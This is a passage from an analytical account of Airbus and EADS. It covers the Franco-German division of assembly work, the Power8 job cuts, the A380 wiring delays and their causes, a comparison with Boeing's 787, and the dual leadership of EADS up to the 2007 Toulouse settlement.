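Toulouse assembled every Airbus until the A321, a longer version of the A320. Building it alongside the A320 would have been simplest, but after what Moxon calls a fierce dispute, the partners set up a new line in Hamburg around 1990. They then settled the wider quarrel by exchanging packages of work. Toulouse kept final assembly of the wide-body A330 and A340 and took over fitting their cabins. Hamburg got final assembly and cabin fitting for the A321 and later the A319.

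This exchange made industrial sense because it brought assembly and cabin fitting together at the same site. France and Germany argued again in the late 1990s over the A318, the smallest member of the family, and Germany won. The A380 was more valuable than any of these, and both countries wanted it. The negotiators seriously considered moving the A320 line from Toulouse to Hamburg as part of a deal, but dropped the idea because Airbus planned to build 30 single-aisle aircraft a month and would need both sites at full capacity.

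| Aircraft | What Toulouse got | What Hamburg got |
|---|---|---|
| A330 and A340 | Final assembly and cabin fitting | No final assembly |
| A320 | Final assembly, which it already had | No final assembly at this stage |
| A318, A319 and A321 | No final assembly | Final assembly and cabin fitting |
| A380 | Final assembly | Cabin fitting |

Under the A380 agreement, Toulouse would assemble the aircraft and Hamburg would fit the cabin, which broke the rule followed in the earlier exchange. Airbus argued that the cabin was unusually important on this aircraft and that Hamburg specialised in cabins. Moxon thought it clear that hard bargaining over national shares had also shaped the decision.

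Running two assembly lines for closely related aircraft probably added only a modest cost once Airbus was selling enough to fill both. Splitting one aircraft between two sites was riskier, because each site depended on the other's work being finished and compatible. Mismatched wiring between Hamburg and Toulouse later caused the worst of the A380's delays.

### How Airbus shared out the cuts

Those delays and a weak dollar forced Airbus to cut costs. Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus for barely 100 days in 2006, left a plan to save €2 billion a year. He called the division of production and management between two nationalities a root cause of the crisis. His successor, Louis Gallois, promised that countries would share any closures and job losses, according to a Guardian report reprinted in Gulf Weekly. Airbus could hardly have avoided such a promise, but it was an early sign that efficiency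 alone would not decide which plants closed or lost jobs.

Gallois had meant to present his plan, called Power8, on 20 February 2007. He postponed it for eight days because the owners could not agree on how to divide work on the next aircraft, the A350. The final plan cut 10,000 jobs over four years, about half of them among temporary workers and subcontractors. The distribution was close to the shares that the partners had held in the old consortium:

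| Country | Share of the consortium before 2000 | Jobs cut under Power8 | Share of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 37.9% | 4,300 | 43% |
| Germany | 37.9% | 3,700 | 37% |
| Britain | 20% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Spain | 4.2% | 400 | 4% |

These figures do not prove that Gallois used a formula. The workforce, like the workshare, had followed the old shares for decades, so an equal percentage cut everywhere would have produced similar figures. But an equal percentage cut is itself a political choice. A company looking only for savings would probably have cut deeply at its least efficient plants and spared the others, wherever they were.

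Airbus also planned to give up all or part of six plants. It would look for partners to invest in Filton in Britain, Méaulte in France and Nordenham in Germany, and it would sell or close Saint-Nazaire-Ville in France and Varel and Laupheim in Germany. Only two sales went through. Thales and Diehl bought Laupheim, and the British engineering firm GKN bought the wing-component business at Filton. Talks over the other four plants failed, and in 2009 Airbus's parent grouped them into two subsidiaries, one French and one German.

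French and German unions both opposed the plan, partly for different reasons. French unions, which called a strike for 6 March, complained that France was losing more jobs than Germany even though the A380's wiring problems had started in Hamburg. German workers stopped work at the plants Airbus wanted to sell. Sharing the cuts may have made the plan acceptable to governments, but it did not convince employees that the plan was fair, because they could compare their losses with those in the other country.

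### Whether the public money paid off

American Compass reports that launch aid came to more than $22 billion by 2018, and that Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after the consortium began. Few private investors would have waited that long, so Airbus probably needed public money to survive, though this doesn't show whether Europeans got good value for it.

In *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (1995), Damien Neven and Paul Seabright simulated competition between aircraft makers to estimate what would have happened without Airbus. They concluded that Europe had probably gained, mainly because Airbus earned profits that would otherwise have gone to American manufacturers. Airlines gained less from lower prices than one might expect when a new competitor arrives, because aircraft become cheaper to build as a manufacturer makes more of them. Dividing the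 market between more firms therefore raised each firm's costs and offset part of the benefit of competition.

The study makes a serious case for Airbus, but its results depend on assumptions about costs that manufacturers kept secret. It also came out before the A380 lost money and before the A320 became one of the best-selling airliners ever. Boeing then bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. If that would have happened even without Airbus, then Airbus has since saved airlines from a near-monopoly, a much larger benefit than a 1995 model could show. The benefit is smaller if competition from Airbus is the reason McDonnell Douglas did not survive as an independent company.

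In either case, the same policy might not work elsewhere. Seabright took up that question a decade later in *National and European Champions*, when Airbus's success had led many people, particularly in France, to propose similar schemes for other industries. Governments had also backed aircraft that failed. *Works in Progress* describes a short-haul jet that struggled to find customers and whose programme collapsed in 1977 once state aid ended. The magazine attributes Airbus's success mainly to its attention to what airlines wanted, which public money allowed but did not guarantee.

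Neven and Seabright's estimate also did not separate the effect of public money from the effect of workshare. Airbus might have done even better with the same loans and complete freedom over where to build. Defenders of workshare usually argue that Airbus could never have had both. Each government had to justify its spending to its own parliament, and a loan that supported a factory at home was far easier to defend than one that supported a factory abroad. On this view, the detours and duplicated lines were necessary to win political consent, and were worth accepting if the alternative was no Airbus.

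The defence is strongest for the A300, which no government was willing to finance alone. It is weaker for later aircraft, because by then Airbus had customers and could borrow more easily. But the company still asked the same four governments for launch aid for the A380, and they could again ask what their countries would get in return.

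## The A380 wiring failure and its causes

Airbus launched the A380, a double-deck airliner with about 555 seats, in December 2000, five months after the creation of EADS. It delivered the first one in October 2007 instead of spring 2006, and deliveries overall slipped by an average of two years, mainly because the electrical wiring did not fit. Many people at the time blamed the company's division between France and Germany. They had fairly good evidence, but the division doesn't explain everything that went wrong.

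### How the wiring went wrong

The wires in an airliner run in harnesses, bundles that workers cut to length and fit with connectors before installing them. Each A380 contains about 530 kilometres of wiring, with 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors, according to *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution* by the French senator Jean-François Le Grand (2006). He describes the wiring as twice as complex as that of the A340-600, previously Airbus's largest aircraft. Airbus had also reduced the space for harnesses to give passengers more room, which left little scope to adjust them later.

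Engineers planned the wiring harnesses using a digital mock-up, a shared 3D model of the whole aircraft. Every site was supposed to enter its parts into the model so that engineers could check whether a cable would reach its connector or run into a bracket. Noël Forgeard, then head of Airbus, asked engineers in all the countries to use the same design program, version 5 of CATIA, from the French firm Dassault Systèmes. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reports that engineers in Germany resisted and kept using version 4. Tom Williams, who ran Airbus's aircraft programmes, says in the article that the Germans then entered their work into the mock-up in ways that distorted the results, and that Airbus was "just storing up a long-term problem."

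CATIA version 4 could already model in three dimensions, although press reports often call it a two-dimensional program. But Hamburg's engineers may well have drawn their wiring in two dimensions, as CNNMoney's *How the wiring unraveled* reports. Airbus's explanation in October 2006, reproduced in domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), was slightly different. The company said that it had introduced the three-dimensional mock-up late and that the people using it were still learning. Both explanations are probably true. Le Grand reports that the Hamburg teams could not update the model as fast as the aircraft changed.

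Andreas Fehring, the manager responsible for getting the A380 into production, told Kingsley-Jones of *Flight International* in summer 2006 that ground tests, flight tests and airlines' cabin choices had all led to more modifications than Airbus expected. Engineers might find, for example, that a power cable ran so close to a signal cable that it caused interference. If they moved the power cable, its new route might be longer than the harness. The A380 also had a lot of aluminium wire, which shortens more than copper when it bends, and the mock-up did not properly allow for this. Williams said a cable laid from the front of the aircraft to the back could end up half a metre short, according to AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006).

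The Hamburg plant built the forward and rear fuselage, and the Toulouse plant joined these sections to the nose and centre fuselage from Saint-Nazaire. Airbus discovered many of the faults only at this stage. Some wires did not reach the next section, and others were too thick to bend where the design required. Airbus had made the problem worse in 2005 by letting plants send unfinished sections to Toulouse, because it did not want to slow production.

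Technicians therefore had to correct the wiring inside assembled aircraft, where ducts and panels hid many of the cables. When a harness was too short, they often had to replace all of it, because each connection added to extend it would have increased the electrical resistance. They also had to repeat each change on every aircraft already built. Fehring gave the example of a simple change that took 100 hours per aircraft, or 1,300 hours for the 13 aircraft that needed it.

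Much of this work took place in Hamburg. Airbus flew assembled aircraft there from Toulouse, and workers tore out the wiring and replaced it by hand, which the company called "haute couture". *Big plane, big problems* (Schwartz, 2007) reports that another 20 aircraft still needed rewiring early in 2007. The Toulouse line was running at a quarter of its intended rate. In Hamburg, Airbus had cut A380 production workers to 28 hours a week on full pay, and still had so little work for them that it sent dozens each day to mop floors that were already clean. Williams did not expect the two sites to have software that would let them work together properly until the end of 2008.

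### The delays and their cost

Airbus announced three delays in sixteen months.

| Date | Slip in deliveries | A380s due by the end of 2009 | Expected loss of operating profit | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2005 | Two to six months | 102 to 107 | Possible penalties for late delivery | BAE Systems up 1.2% |
| 13 June 2006 | A further six to seven months | 76 to 80 | About €500 million a year from 2007 to 2010 | EADS down 26% the next day |
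| 3 October 2006 | A further year on average | 39 | €4.8 billion in total from 2006 to 2010 | EADS down 7% the next morning |

The first delay, which DW's *Airbus A380 Six Months Behind Schedule* (2005) reported, does not seem to have alarmed investors much. Shares in BAE Systems, which owned a fifth of Airbus, rose on the news. According to Fox News' *Deliveries of Airbus A380 Superjumbo Delayed*, one analyst thought the €1.45 billion of cost overruns Airbus had already announced might include the penalties for the delay.

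The second announcement was much worse. EADS told investors in *Revised Airbus A380 delivery schedule* (2006) that it would probably deliver only nine aircraft in 2007, down from 20 to 25 in the previous plan, according to FlightGlobal. EADS expected to lose money on repairs and on compensation to airlines, and to earn some of its profit later than planned. The fall of 26 per cent comes from Le Grand and Ries's French Senate report, *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution* (2007).

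In September EADS warned of another delay but could not say how long it would be. In October it cut planned 2007 deliveries from nine aircraft to one. This added €2.8 billion to the €2 billion loss EADS had already forecast (Harrison, 2006, *Airbus superjumbo disaster to cost £3bn and thousands of jobs*). EADS shares fell 7 per cent the next morning (Champion, 2006, *Air industry reels at A380 delay*), probably less than in June because investors already expected bad news.

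Louis Gallois, who took over Airbus that month, told French deputies in November that the delays would also cost €6.3 billion in cash by 2010. Airbus would recover some of the lost profit later, but not all of it, according to the record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 12* (2006). Airbus lost few orders to the delays at first. FedEx cancelled and bought from Boeing, but the passenger airlines kept their orders.

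Airbus (2007) reported that EADS's operating profit fell from €2.9 billion in 2005 to €399 million in 2006. The A380 was only one reason, along with A350 costs and a weak dollar. Gallois told the deputies that each ten-cent fall in the dollar cost Airbus about €1 billion a year. The A380 delays cost almost as much, at €4.8 billion over five years, or an average of €960 million a year.

Airbus had to revise the schedule again in May 2008, when it was moving from hand-wired aircraft to normal production (Airbus 2008). It had delivered four A380s by then.

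### The evidence that national division was to blame

Gallois told the deputies that the underlying cause of the wiring problem was that Airbus had never become one company. Its four founding firms had merged legally but had hardly changed how they organised production. He agreed with his predecessor, Christian Streiff, who had come from outside the company. Streiff had found that each country had kept its own chain of command alongside Airbus's official international hierarchy, as well as its own way of organising factories.

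The software dispute is the clearest example. In an ordinary company, a chief executive can usually make all the engineers use one program. Forgeard asked for this, but the engineers in Hamburg kept using the old version. He may not have tried very hard, but Streiff's diagnosis suggests why an order from the head of Airbus might carry little weight in a German plant.

Experience did not spread between the countries either. Le Grand points out that the French teams had already learned to design wiring with the three-dimensional tools on the A340-600, while the Hamburg teams, which did part of the A380 wiring, had not. Airbus sent experienced staff to help the beginners and set up multinational teams only after the crisis began, though it could have done both years earlier.

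Paul Seabright's *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms* (2011) makes a broader version of this complaint, that a government's support may harm a firm in ways that are hard to see. Public accounts show launch aid but not how political backing affects a manager's behaviour. FlightGlobal reported that country managers at EADS sought their politicians' support in internal fights over work and resources. A manager with a minister's backing is difficult to overrule, and colleagues may not try. This could explain why nobody forced Hamburg to change its software, but there is no direct evidence that a politician intervened in that dispute.

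Most of the people who blamed national division also had a motive for blaming it. Gallois was trying to win support for a restructuring plan that would integrate the company. Forgeard, who had lost his job over the delays, told the Senate that they began with mistakes in Hamburg. Jean-François Knepper, a union leader in Toulouse, accused the Germans of hiding the problem to protect their jobs, when both countries were expecting job cuts. Gallois's account is the most credible because he needed both sides' cooperation when he gave it and had little to gain from offending the Germans.

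### How the bad news travelled

Airbus took a long time to admit how serious the problem was, and much of the delay in recognising it came after the faulty sections had reached France. Even if the Germans hid the problem, that would probably explain only part of the delay.

Airbus first noticed bottlenecks in the wiring work in spring 2005. Similar problems in the test aircraft that year delayed first flights by months. By June 2006, the Toulouse plant had stopped joining sections for new aircraft for two months while teams repaired the aircraft already assembled. FlightGlobal asked at the time how managers could have missed the problems in a plant a few kilometres from their headquarters. National loyalties in Hamburg may explain why the faults reached Toulouse, but they don't explain why senior managers in Toulouse underestimated them for another year.

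Forgeard gave the Senate a simpler explanation. He said that once Airbus's managers knew about the faults, they trusted their remedies too much and misjudged how long the repairs would take. This is a common mistake on large projects. The managers made it again in June 2006, despite having good reason to be careful, and had to add another year to the schedule in October.

A later legal case also suggests that the problem looked ordinary for a long time. France's financial markets regulator investigated whether EADS executives had sold shares in early 2006 because they knew about the delays. In November 2009 its sanctions commission cleared them, and also cleared EADS of misinforming the public. *Chronique droit financier et boursier* (De Vauplane, Daigre and colleagues, 2010) explains that in March 2006 the executives knew of a delay to only one aircraft out of 27. The commission considered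 such difficulties normal in aircraft manufacturing. Three months later, Airbus had to remove at least 11 aircraft from the following year's deliveries. Either the problem grew very quickly or the people who understood it had not told the executives.

Rivalry within the French camp may have contributed too. Arnaud Lagardère, one of the two chairmen of EADS, told the Senate that Forgeard, the head of Airbus, had stopped paying attention to the A380 because he was lobbying ministries for a more senior post, then held by another Frenchman, Philippe Camus. Lagardère had his own conduct to defend, but Le Grand and Ries accepted the point and gave these rivalries a large share of the blame.

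### Complexity and ordinary mismanagement

A company from a single country could have made several of the same mistakes. Airbus tried to develop the aircraft, customize it for each airline and increase production at the same time. Fehring told Kingsley-Jones that the company had planned for some unexpected changes but had used up its whole margin. The A380 was the first airliner with electrically operated passenger doors, and it had a new onboard computer network and a screen at every seat. All of this needed wiring, and airlines kept changing their cabins after the deadline for settling them.

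Le Grand and Ries concluded that governance was far from the only cause, arguing that EADS's other programmes and divisions had not had comparable difficulties under the same owners. This argument looks weaker now because the A400M, a military transport, later ran into serious trouble. Gallois said in 2010 that the A380 and the A400M had both shown that EADS was "not managing problems in an integrated way".

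But Airbus delivered 434 aircraft in 2006, a record, and nearly all of them also combined work from France, Germany, Britain and Spain. Most belonged to the A320 family, which Toulouse and Hamburg had been building for years, so the divided company could build a familiar aircraft well. Its engineers had long since settled how the A320's sections fitted together, and the plants could work separately without much risk. On the A380, the design was still changing every week, and each change could affect a part that another country was making. Le Grand and Ries similarly thought that, beyond a certain level of complexity, the company's leadership was too weak to keep the project coherent or correct mistakes in time.

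### The comparison with Boeing's 787

Boeing, which had one chief executive and no government among its owners, was developing the 787 during the same years. Baudin (2017) notes that the 787 programme ran more than three years late, compared with two for the A380, and that delays of several years had become normal for new airliners. In *Airbus retools its top leadership*, a July 2007 radio report on the end of EADS's dual leadership, Beard contrasted Airbus's troubles with Boeing's "highly successful" new aircraft, although no 787 had yet flown.

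Boeing avoided Airbus's software problem because its partners, at 135 sites in about two dozen countries, all worked in one design system, which included CATIA version 5, according to Manufacturing Management's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*. Common software would probably have prevented many of the A380's faults, but it does not guarantee that an aircraft will be on time.

Boeing ran into difficulty because it had handed over too much of the work. It kept only about a third and, for the first time, had outside firms design and build the whole wing (Horng and Bozdogan, *Comparative Analysis of Supply Chain Management Practices by Boeing and Airbus*, 2007). Boeing set the general rules for how the sections should meet, left its main suppliers to work out the details, and stepped in when they disagreed. When it used outside suppliers, Airbus controlled these details itself,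 and it seems to have supervised those suppliers more closely than it did its own plant in Hamburg.

The University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), by researchers led by Michael Pecht, blames the 787's problems on this arrangement, which made the work harder to coordinate and weakened Boeing's oversight of quality. On this account, Boeing, like Airbus, divided a new and complicated design among organisations it could not coordinate well enough. But the 787 also had its own technical difficulties, since about half of it by weight was composite material, so the length of its delay is only a rough guide to what a unified Airbus would have achieved.

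Boeing was much freer than Airbus to correct the mistake. It had outsourced to save money and share risk, and it could reverse that decision. In 2009 it bought the South Carolina factory where Vought, one of its partners, was struggling to build fuselage sections. At Airbus, Gallois told the deputies that any reorganisation had to respect the agreed division of production, which gave France and Germany 35 per cent each, Britain 20 per cent and Spain 10 per cent.

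### How much of the delay shared control explains

The A380 would probably have been late under any owners, because its schedule was ambitious and new airliners are often late. Those two facts can explain the first delay, of up to six months, without reference to France and Germany's shared control of Airbus.

The next two delays added about a year and a half, and shared control probably caused much of that. It had allowed Hamburg to keep separate tools and had left the plant without experience the French teams already had. It also slowed the repairs, because Airbus had split the final work on each aircraft between two cities about 1,200 kilometres apart. But Airbus's managers also let unfinished sections leave the plants and twice underestimated the remaining work. Nobody can say exactly how many months each cause added.

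The governments were mostly indirectly responsible, because they had made it politically difficult to interfere with each country's plants. Even during the recovery, Williams said that the simplest industrial solution was not always available because a solution also had to work politically, according to The Seattle Times. But the governments did not choose Hamburg's software, and Airbus could have trained the engineers there without changing who owned the company.

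## Two chairmen and two chief executives, 2000 to 2007

For its first seven years EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each pair. The founders chose this arrangement so that neither country would feel it had handed its aerospace industry to the other. The first two chief executives got on well, and the company prospered. The fight over who would succeed them began in 2004. Between June 2005 and August 2007, Airbus, the largest part of EADS, had five chief executives.

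### Who appointed whom

Two shareholders controlled EADS. In 2002, DaimlerChrysler, the carmaker that had owned DASA, and Sogeade, a French holding company, each held 30.2 per cent. The French state owned half of Sogeade, and the Lagardère group and its financial partners owned the other half. The Spanish state held another 5.5 per cent of EADS. A contract between these owners determined who filled the top posts, and EADS's *Reference Document, Financial Year 2001* (2002) sets out the rules.

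The board had up to eleven members. DaimlerChrysler and Sogeade each nominated five, including one who had to be independent of the founders, and Spain nominated the eleventh. The board appointed one chairman and one chief executive from each side's nominees. The first chairmen were Manfred Bischoff of DaimlerChrysler and Jean-Luc Lagardère, whose son Arnaud succeeded him in 2003. The first chief executives were Rainer Hertrich, who had run DASA, and Philippe Camus, who had run Aérospatiale-Matra.

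A board decision needed seven votes, and a side that won over the Spanish director still had only six. Le Grand and Ries explain that the founders chose this rule because they did not want Spain to decide between France and Germany. If one side had an empty seat, its remaining directors could cast as many votes as the other side's directors.

When managers or directors disagreed, they passed the question up to another Franco-German pair:

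| Who disagreed | Who dealt with it next |
|---|---|
| Members of the executive committee, including the heads of divisions | The two chief executives, though a dissenting member could ask them to seek the chairmen's opinion |
| The two chief executives | The two chairmen |
| The board | Jean-Luc Lagardère and the chief executive of DaimlerChrysler |

Nobody in any of these pairs had a casting vote. A disputed question that shareholders were entitled to decide could go to a general meeting where the founders' votes would not count, which would have left the decision to outside investors, who owned about 31 per cent of the company. But shareholders do not make most business decisions, so this remedy could rarely be used.

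The chief executives ran the company day to day, but the board approved the strategy, the annual budget, any major reorganisation and investments of more than €200 million. According to Le Grand and Ries, the board could also veto the appointment of senior managers inside the divisions, a power they considered excessive.

Camus and Hertrich divided their direct reports by nationality. Germans answered to Camus and everyone else to Hertrich, according to Aviation Strategy's *EADS* (2000), an early and rather hostile assessment of the company. Noël Forgeard, the French head of Airbus, therefore answered to Hertrich, a German in Munich. The rule presumably stopped each chief executive from running his own country's half of the company.

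Nationality mattered below the top level too. Doyle reported in *Flight International* in 2000 that of the first 52 senior managers EADS named, 25 were French, 23 German and four Spanish. EADS executives told him that the posts had gone to the best candidates, but conceded that "every nation should be fairly represented". The company also kept head offices in both Paris and Munich, although it mostly placed each central function in only one of them.

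### Why it seemed to work

Camus and Hertrich spoke by video phone every day and told *Aviation Strategy* that they settled their differences by being completely frank. They had McKinsey consultants to tell them whether a quarrel between managers was about substance or only culture. FlightGlobal described their working and personal relationship as strong. Each oversaw his own parts of the business and dealt with his own country's shareholders and government.

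Having a chief executive from each country was also useful for sales. Outside Airbus, EADS sold mostly to governments, and Hertrich told FlightGlobal that this usually required a "national face". The French defence ministry in particular expected to deal with a Frenchman.

The results were good. The space business recovered, the helicopter business grew, and Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries. Early in 2005, Camus expected to report an operating profit of €2.3 billion for 2004. Even Flight International, which had urged EADS for years to give up the dual structure, conceded in July 2007 that the structure had appeared to work under the first pair.

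But Camus and Hertrich had to agree on less than their titles suggest, because the divisions were fully responsible for their own results and the two chief executives mostly left them alone. EADS's guiding principle was "subsidiarity", a European Union term for taking decisions at the lowest possible level. Doyle reported that the company adopted it to reduce friction over nationally sensitive decisions.

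Airbus had the most freedom. It earned almost two-thirds of EADS's revenue and nearly four-fifths of its profit in 2004, but Forgeard answered to Hertrich only in name, according to FlightGlobal. He also sat on the EADS board, which supervised Hertrich. Le Grand and Ries concluded that the chairmen and the heads of the subsidiaries, not the chief executives, held the real power in EADS. Arnaud Lagardère told them he found this unsatisfactory.

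Luck also helped. Gallois said in FlightGlobal's *Competence more important than citizenship for EADS* that a strong dollar and Boeing's difficulties had hidden the company's internal problems. Boeing had spent part of those years on the Sonic Cruiser, a fast airliner it never built. The early success therefore shows that two chief executives can work together if they like each other and the business is doing well. It gives little evidence of how they would have handled a crisis at Airbus, since neither of them really ran Airbus.

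### The fight over the succession

Both chief executives' contracts ended in 2005. Hertrich told colleagues in the summer of 2004 that he would leave, and he would have stayed only as sole chief executive, according to Aviation Strategy's *Could EADS become Airbus or FADS?* (2005). Forgeard wanted Camus's job and had close ties to the French president, Jacques Chirac. He also suggested that he should be the sole chief executive of EADS.

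Many outsiders thought having one chief executive was sensible. DaimlerChrysler objected because this would have put a Frenchman in sole charge. It was also worried by the French government's proposal that EADS take over Thales, a French defence electronics company in which the state held 31 per cent. The takeover would have made EADS mostly French in its assets and business as well as its leadership. The Germans indicated that they might accept a Frenchman at the head of both EADS and Airbus, but only if the French government withdrew and let EADS behave like a private company.

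The quarrel soon became public. Hertrich complained in a German newspaper that "personal ambition" was behind the French moves. Late in 2004 the main owners agreed to keep two chief executives, and Chirac dropped the idea of promoting Forgeard to sole head, according to a Financial Times report summarised in DW's *No Single EADS Chief*. The owners chose Forgeard and Tom Enders, the head of the defence division, as the next pair. Forgeard kept arguing for a single post. DW's *'Calm' Urged in EADS Leadership Debate* (22 December 2004) reports that Enders asked him to stop discussing such questions in public.

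Camus had agreed to resign to avoid a power struggle. He told journalists that the campaign to replace him was "pitiful" and that the EADS board had never discussed his successor, FlightGlobal reported. The company's rules required the board to appoint the chief executives. Arnaud Lagardère later told the Senate that Francis Mer, a former French economy minister, had used his influence on Forgeard's behalf. Le Grand and Ries believed that the state's only formal power over the French seats was to veto names that Lagardère proposed, but in practice ministers had considerably more influence.

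By the end of 2004 the owners had agreed on the two names, but they took another six months to complete the appointments because they disagreed over control of Airbus. Under the existing rule, the German chief executive supervised Airbus as long as a Frenchman ran it. Forgeard wanted to keep supervising Airbus himself, which would in effect have made him the head of EADS and Enders his deputy. DaimlerChrysler also refused to let Forgeard's deputy, Gérard Blanc, take over Airbus, because Blanc had lobbied hard for Toulouse to assemble the A380.

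The two sides settled the dispute by putting a German in charge of Airbus. By late May 2005, DaimlerChrysler and the French shareholders had agreed on Gustav Humbert, Airbus's second-in-command, according to a newspaper report cited in DW's *Germany, France Pick German Airbus CEO* (2005). A German head of Airbus could report to the French chief executive without breaking the old rule. Germany got a post that only Frenchmen had held, and Forgeard kept his authority over Airbus. EADS announced the settlement on 25 June, according to Space Daily's *EADS Names New Leaders* (2005), about nine months after the dispute began.

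The owners also gave EADS two chief operating officers, the German Hans Peter Ring and the Frenchman Jean-Paul Gut, each reporting to a different chief executive. The heads of the military transport division, the North American business and human resources reported to both chief executives. An analyst told FlightGlobal that the Germans had not won, despite appearances, because the French still controlled both Airbus and EADS.

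FlightGlobal blamed both sides. It said that Forgeard and his allies in Paris had started the trouble, but that the Germans were holding EADS back from becoming a normal international company because they feared French industry would overwhelm their own. The magazine had earlier suggested appointing a single chief executive from a neutral country, such as Britain, Italy, Spain or even the United States. The owners do not seem to have considered this seriously. Each side probably cared more about having its own candidate than about keeping the other side's out.

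While they argued, Airbus was preparing the A380 for its first flight and noticing the first bottlenecks in its wiring. Dual leadership made the succession fight longer, because every appointment on one side changed what the other side would accept. But a company with one chief executive can also lose months to such a fight, and part of this one was between two Frenchmen.

### The resignations of 2006

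The new team lasted a year. On 13 June 2006 Airbus announced the second A380 delay, and EADS's share price collapsed. Three days later the French financial markets regulator, the AMF, opened an inquiry into who had sold shares before the fall, according to the Assemblée nationale. Forgeard, one of the executives who had sold shares a few months earlier, denied having known about the delays. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that Lagardère and DaimlerChrysler had also reduced their stakes weeks before the news.

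Forgeard and Humbert resigned on 2 July. Louis Gallois, who ran the French railways and had once headed Aérospatiale, replaced Forgeard as co-chief executive. Christian Streiff, an executive from the French industrial group Saint-Gobain, became head of Airbus. Airbus (2006) published the new reporting lines, under which Airbus reported to the German co-chief executive instead of the French one. The table compares them with the earlier arrangements.

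| Division | From 2000 | From June 2005 | From July 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Forgeard (French) to Hertrich (German) | Humbert (German) to Forgeard (French) | Streiff (French) to Enders (German) |
| Defence | Enders (German) to Camus (French) | Zoller (German) to Enders (German) | Zoller (German) to Gallois (French) |
| Space | Auque (French) to Hertrich (German) | Auque (French) to Forgeard (French) | Auque (French) to Gallois (French) |
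| Helicopters | Part of another division | Brégier (French) to Enders (German) | Brégier (French) to Gallois (French) |

François Auque ran the space business throughout and had three superiors in little more than a year. Airbus was the only division where the owners always paired a manager from one country with a superior from the other. They relaxed the rule for the smaller divisions, probably because those divisions mattered less.

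The share-dealing case lasted almost nine years. A criminal investigation began in November 2006, after small shareholders complained. In 2009 the AMF cleared 17 executives, including Forgeard and Enders, according to The National's *EADS cleared after inquiry*, but the criminal case remained open. When it reached the Paris criminal court, the defence challenged the law that allowed a trial after the regulator had found the defendants not guilty, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Double jeopardy for market abuse in France* explains. In March 2015 France's Constitutional Council struck down the provisions that permitted both regulatory and criminal proceedings. The criminal case ended without a verdict on what the executives had known.

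The allegations did their damage much earlier, in the summer of 2006, when the company's leaders were under suspicion just as they had to explain the A380 delays and ask employees to accept cuts. Gallois and Enders admitted that July that EADS's reputation was at stake, in a statement reproduced in CAPA's *Tom Enders and Louis Gallois to jointly lead EADS*.

### Streiff's departure and Gallois's two jobs

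Streiff had spent 26 years at Saint-Gobain and belonged to neither aerospace camp, which helped him diagnose the problem but was less useful for solving it. He reported to Enders, whom the EADS board had also nominated to chair Airbus's shareholder committee. The EADS board still had to approve any major reorganisation, and the French and German owners had nominated ten of its eleven members. Streiff therefore needed the board's approval for a plan to close plants in both France and Germany, and he had no way to compel it.

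Streiff wanted the authority to carry out his restructuring plan himself. The owners would not give him as much as he asked for, and he resigned in October 2006 after about 100 days. His departure suggests that replacing a manager who had national allies with an outsider was not enough, because the outsider had to work through the same board without allies on it.

Gallois then took over Airbus while remaining co-chief executive of EADS. If EADS had kept July's reporting lines, he would have reported to Enders as head of Airbus while being his equal at EADS. Ring became finance director of both companies. These shared appointments brought Airbus and its parent closer together than they had ever been. Le Grand and Ries credited Gallois's double role with ending Airbus's excessive independence.

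Gallois held two of the most important posts in the group, but this did not settle disputes between the owners. During the quarrel over the A350 work early in 2007, he still had to wait for France and Germany to agree. Scott Babka, an analyst at the bank JP Morgan, told Mallinder shortly before the July summit that the EADS board was "there to create gridlock". He thought the company's complicated management was part of the reason its shares sold at a discount.

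### The Toulouse settlement of July 2007

Nicolas Sarkozy, who had become French president in May, met the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, at Airbus's headquarters in Toulouse on 16 July 2007. They announced that EADS would have one chairman and one chief executive. Sarkozy said that EADS and Airbus should be managed "like companies and not like international organizations", according to CBS News' *Airbus Parent Abandons Dual CEO Structure*.

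The deal shared out the posts as follows. The last column shows who held them after the planned rotation of nationalities, which took place in 2012.

| Post | Before the deal | Under the deal | After the 2012 rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman of EADS | Arnaud Lagardère (French) and Rüdiger Grube (German) | Grube | Lagardère |
| Chief executive of EADS | Gallois (French) and Enders (German) | Gallois | Enders |
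| Chief executive of Airbus | Gallois | Enders | Fabrice Brégier (French) |

Brégier stayed on as chief operating officer of Airbus under Enders, and Ring remained finance director of both companies. *Flight International* had predicted the reverse arrangement at EADS, with Enders as chief executive and Lagardère as chairman, which came about five years later.

Lagardère's *EADS core shareholders decide on changes in management and leadership structure* (2007) states that when the managers' five-year terms ended, the nationalities would alternate and Arnaud Lagardère would succeed Grube. EADS's own version of the announcement, republished in DefenceTalk's *Changes in Management and Leadership Structure of EADS* (2007), is almost identical but omits this passage. EADS may have thought that promising to choose future leaders by nationality would appear to contradict its promise, in the same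 announcement, to appoint the "best man for the job".

The deal also changed the board. DaimlerChrysler and Sogeade each gave up two seats, and the owners agreed to propose four independent directors. The other seven would be the chairman, the chief executive, two representatives from each side and one from Spain. Most decisions now needed only a simple majority. Previously, the five directors nominated by one side could block any decision by voting together, because the other six votes were not enough to pass it. With the German chairman and the French chief executive counted on their own sides, each side now had three of the eleven votes, too few to block a majority.

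The chief executive gained more freedom too. He and his executive committee could approve investments below €350 million and appoint the managers of most subsidiaries without asking the board.

Merkel's aides and several analysts considered the deal a German success, and the French union CFTC accused Sarkozy of letting the Germans take over almost everything, according to Mail & Guardian's *Germans in charge* (2007). Jean-François Knepper, the Toulouse union leader who had earlier blamed Hamburg for the wiring, predicted that the same power struggles would continue among people with different titles. The shares rose by only 0.3 per cent. If investors had believed that dual leadership was the company's main problem, the shares should have risen more when it was abolished, though investors may have expected the deal for some time.

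### Whether EADS could have done without dual leadership

Sarkozy believed no company could succeed with two nationalities in command at every level. Le Grand and Ries partly agreed. They thought the dual structure slowed managers' reactions and encouraged people to think in national blocs.

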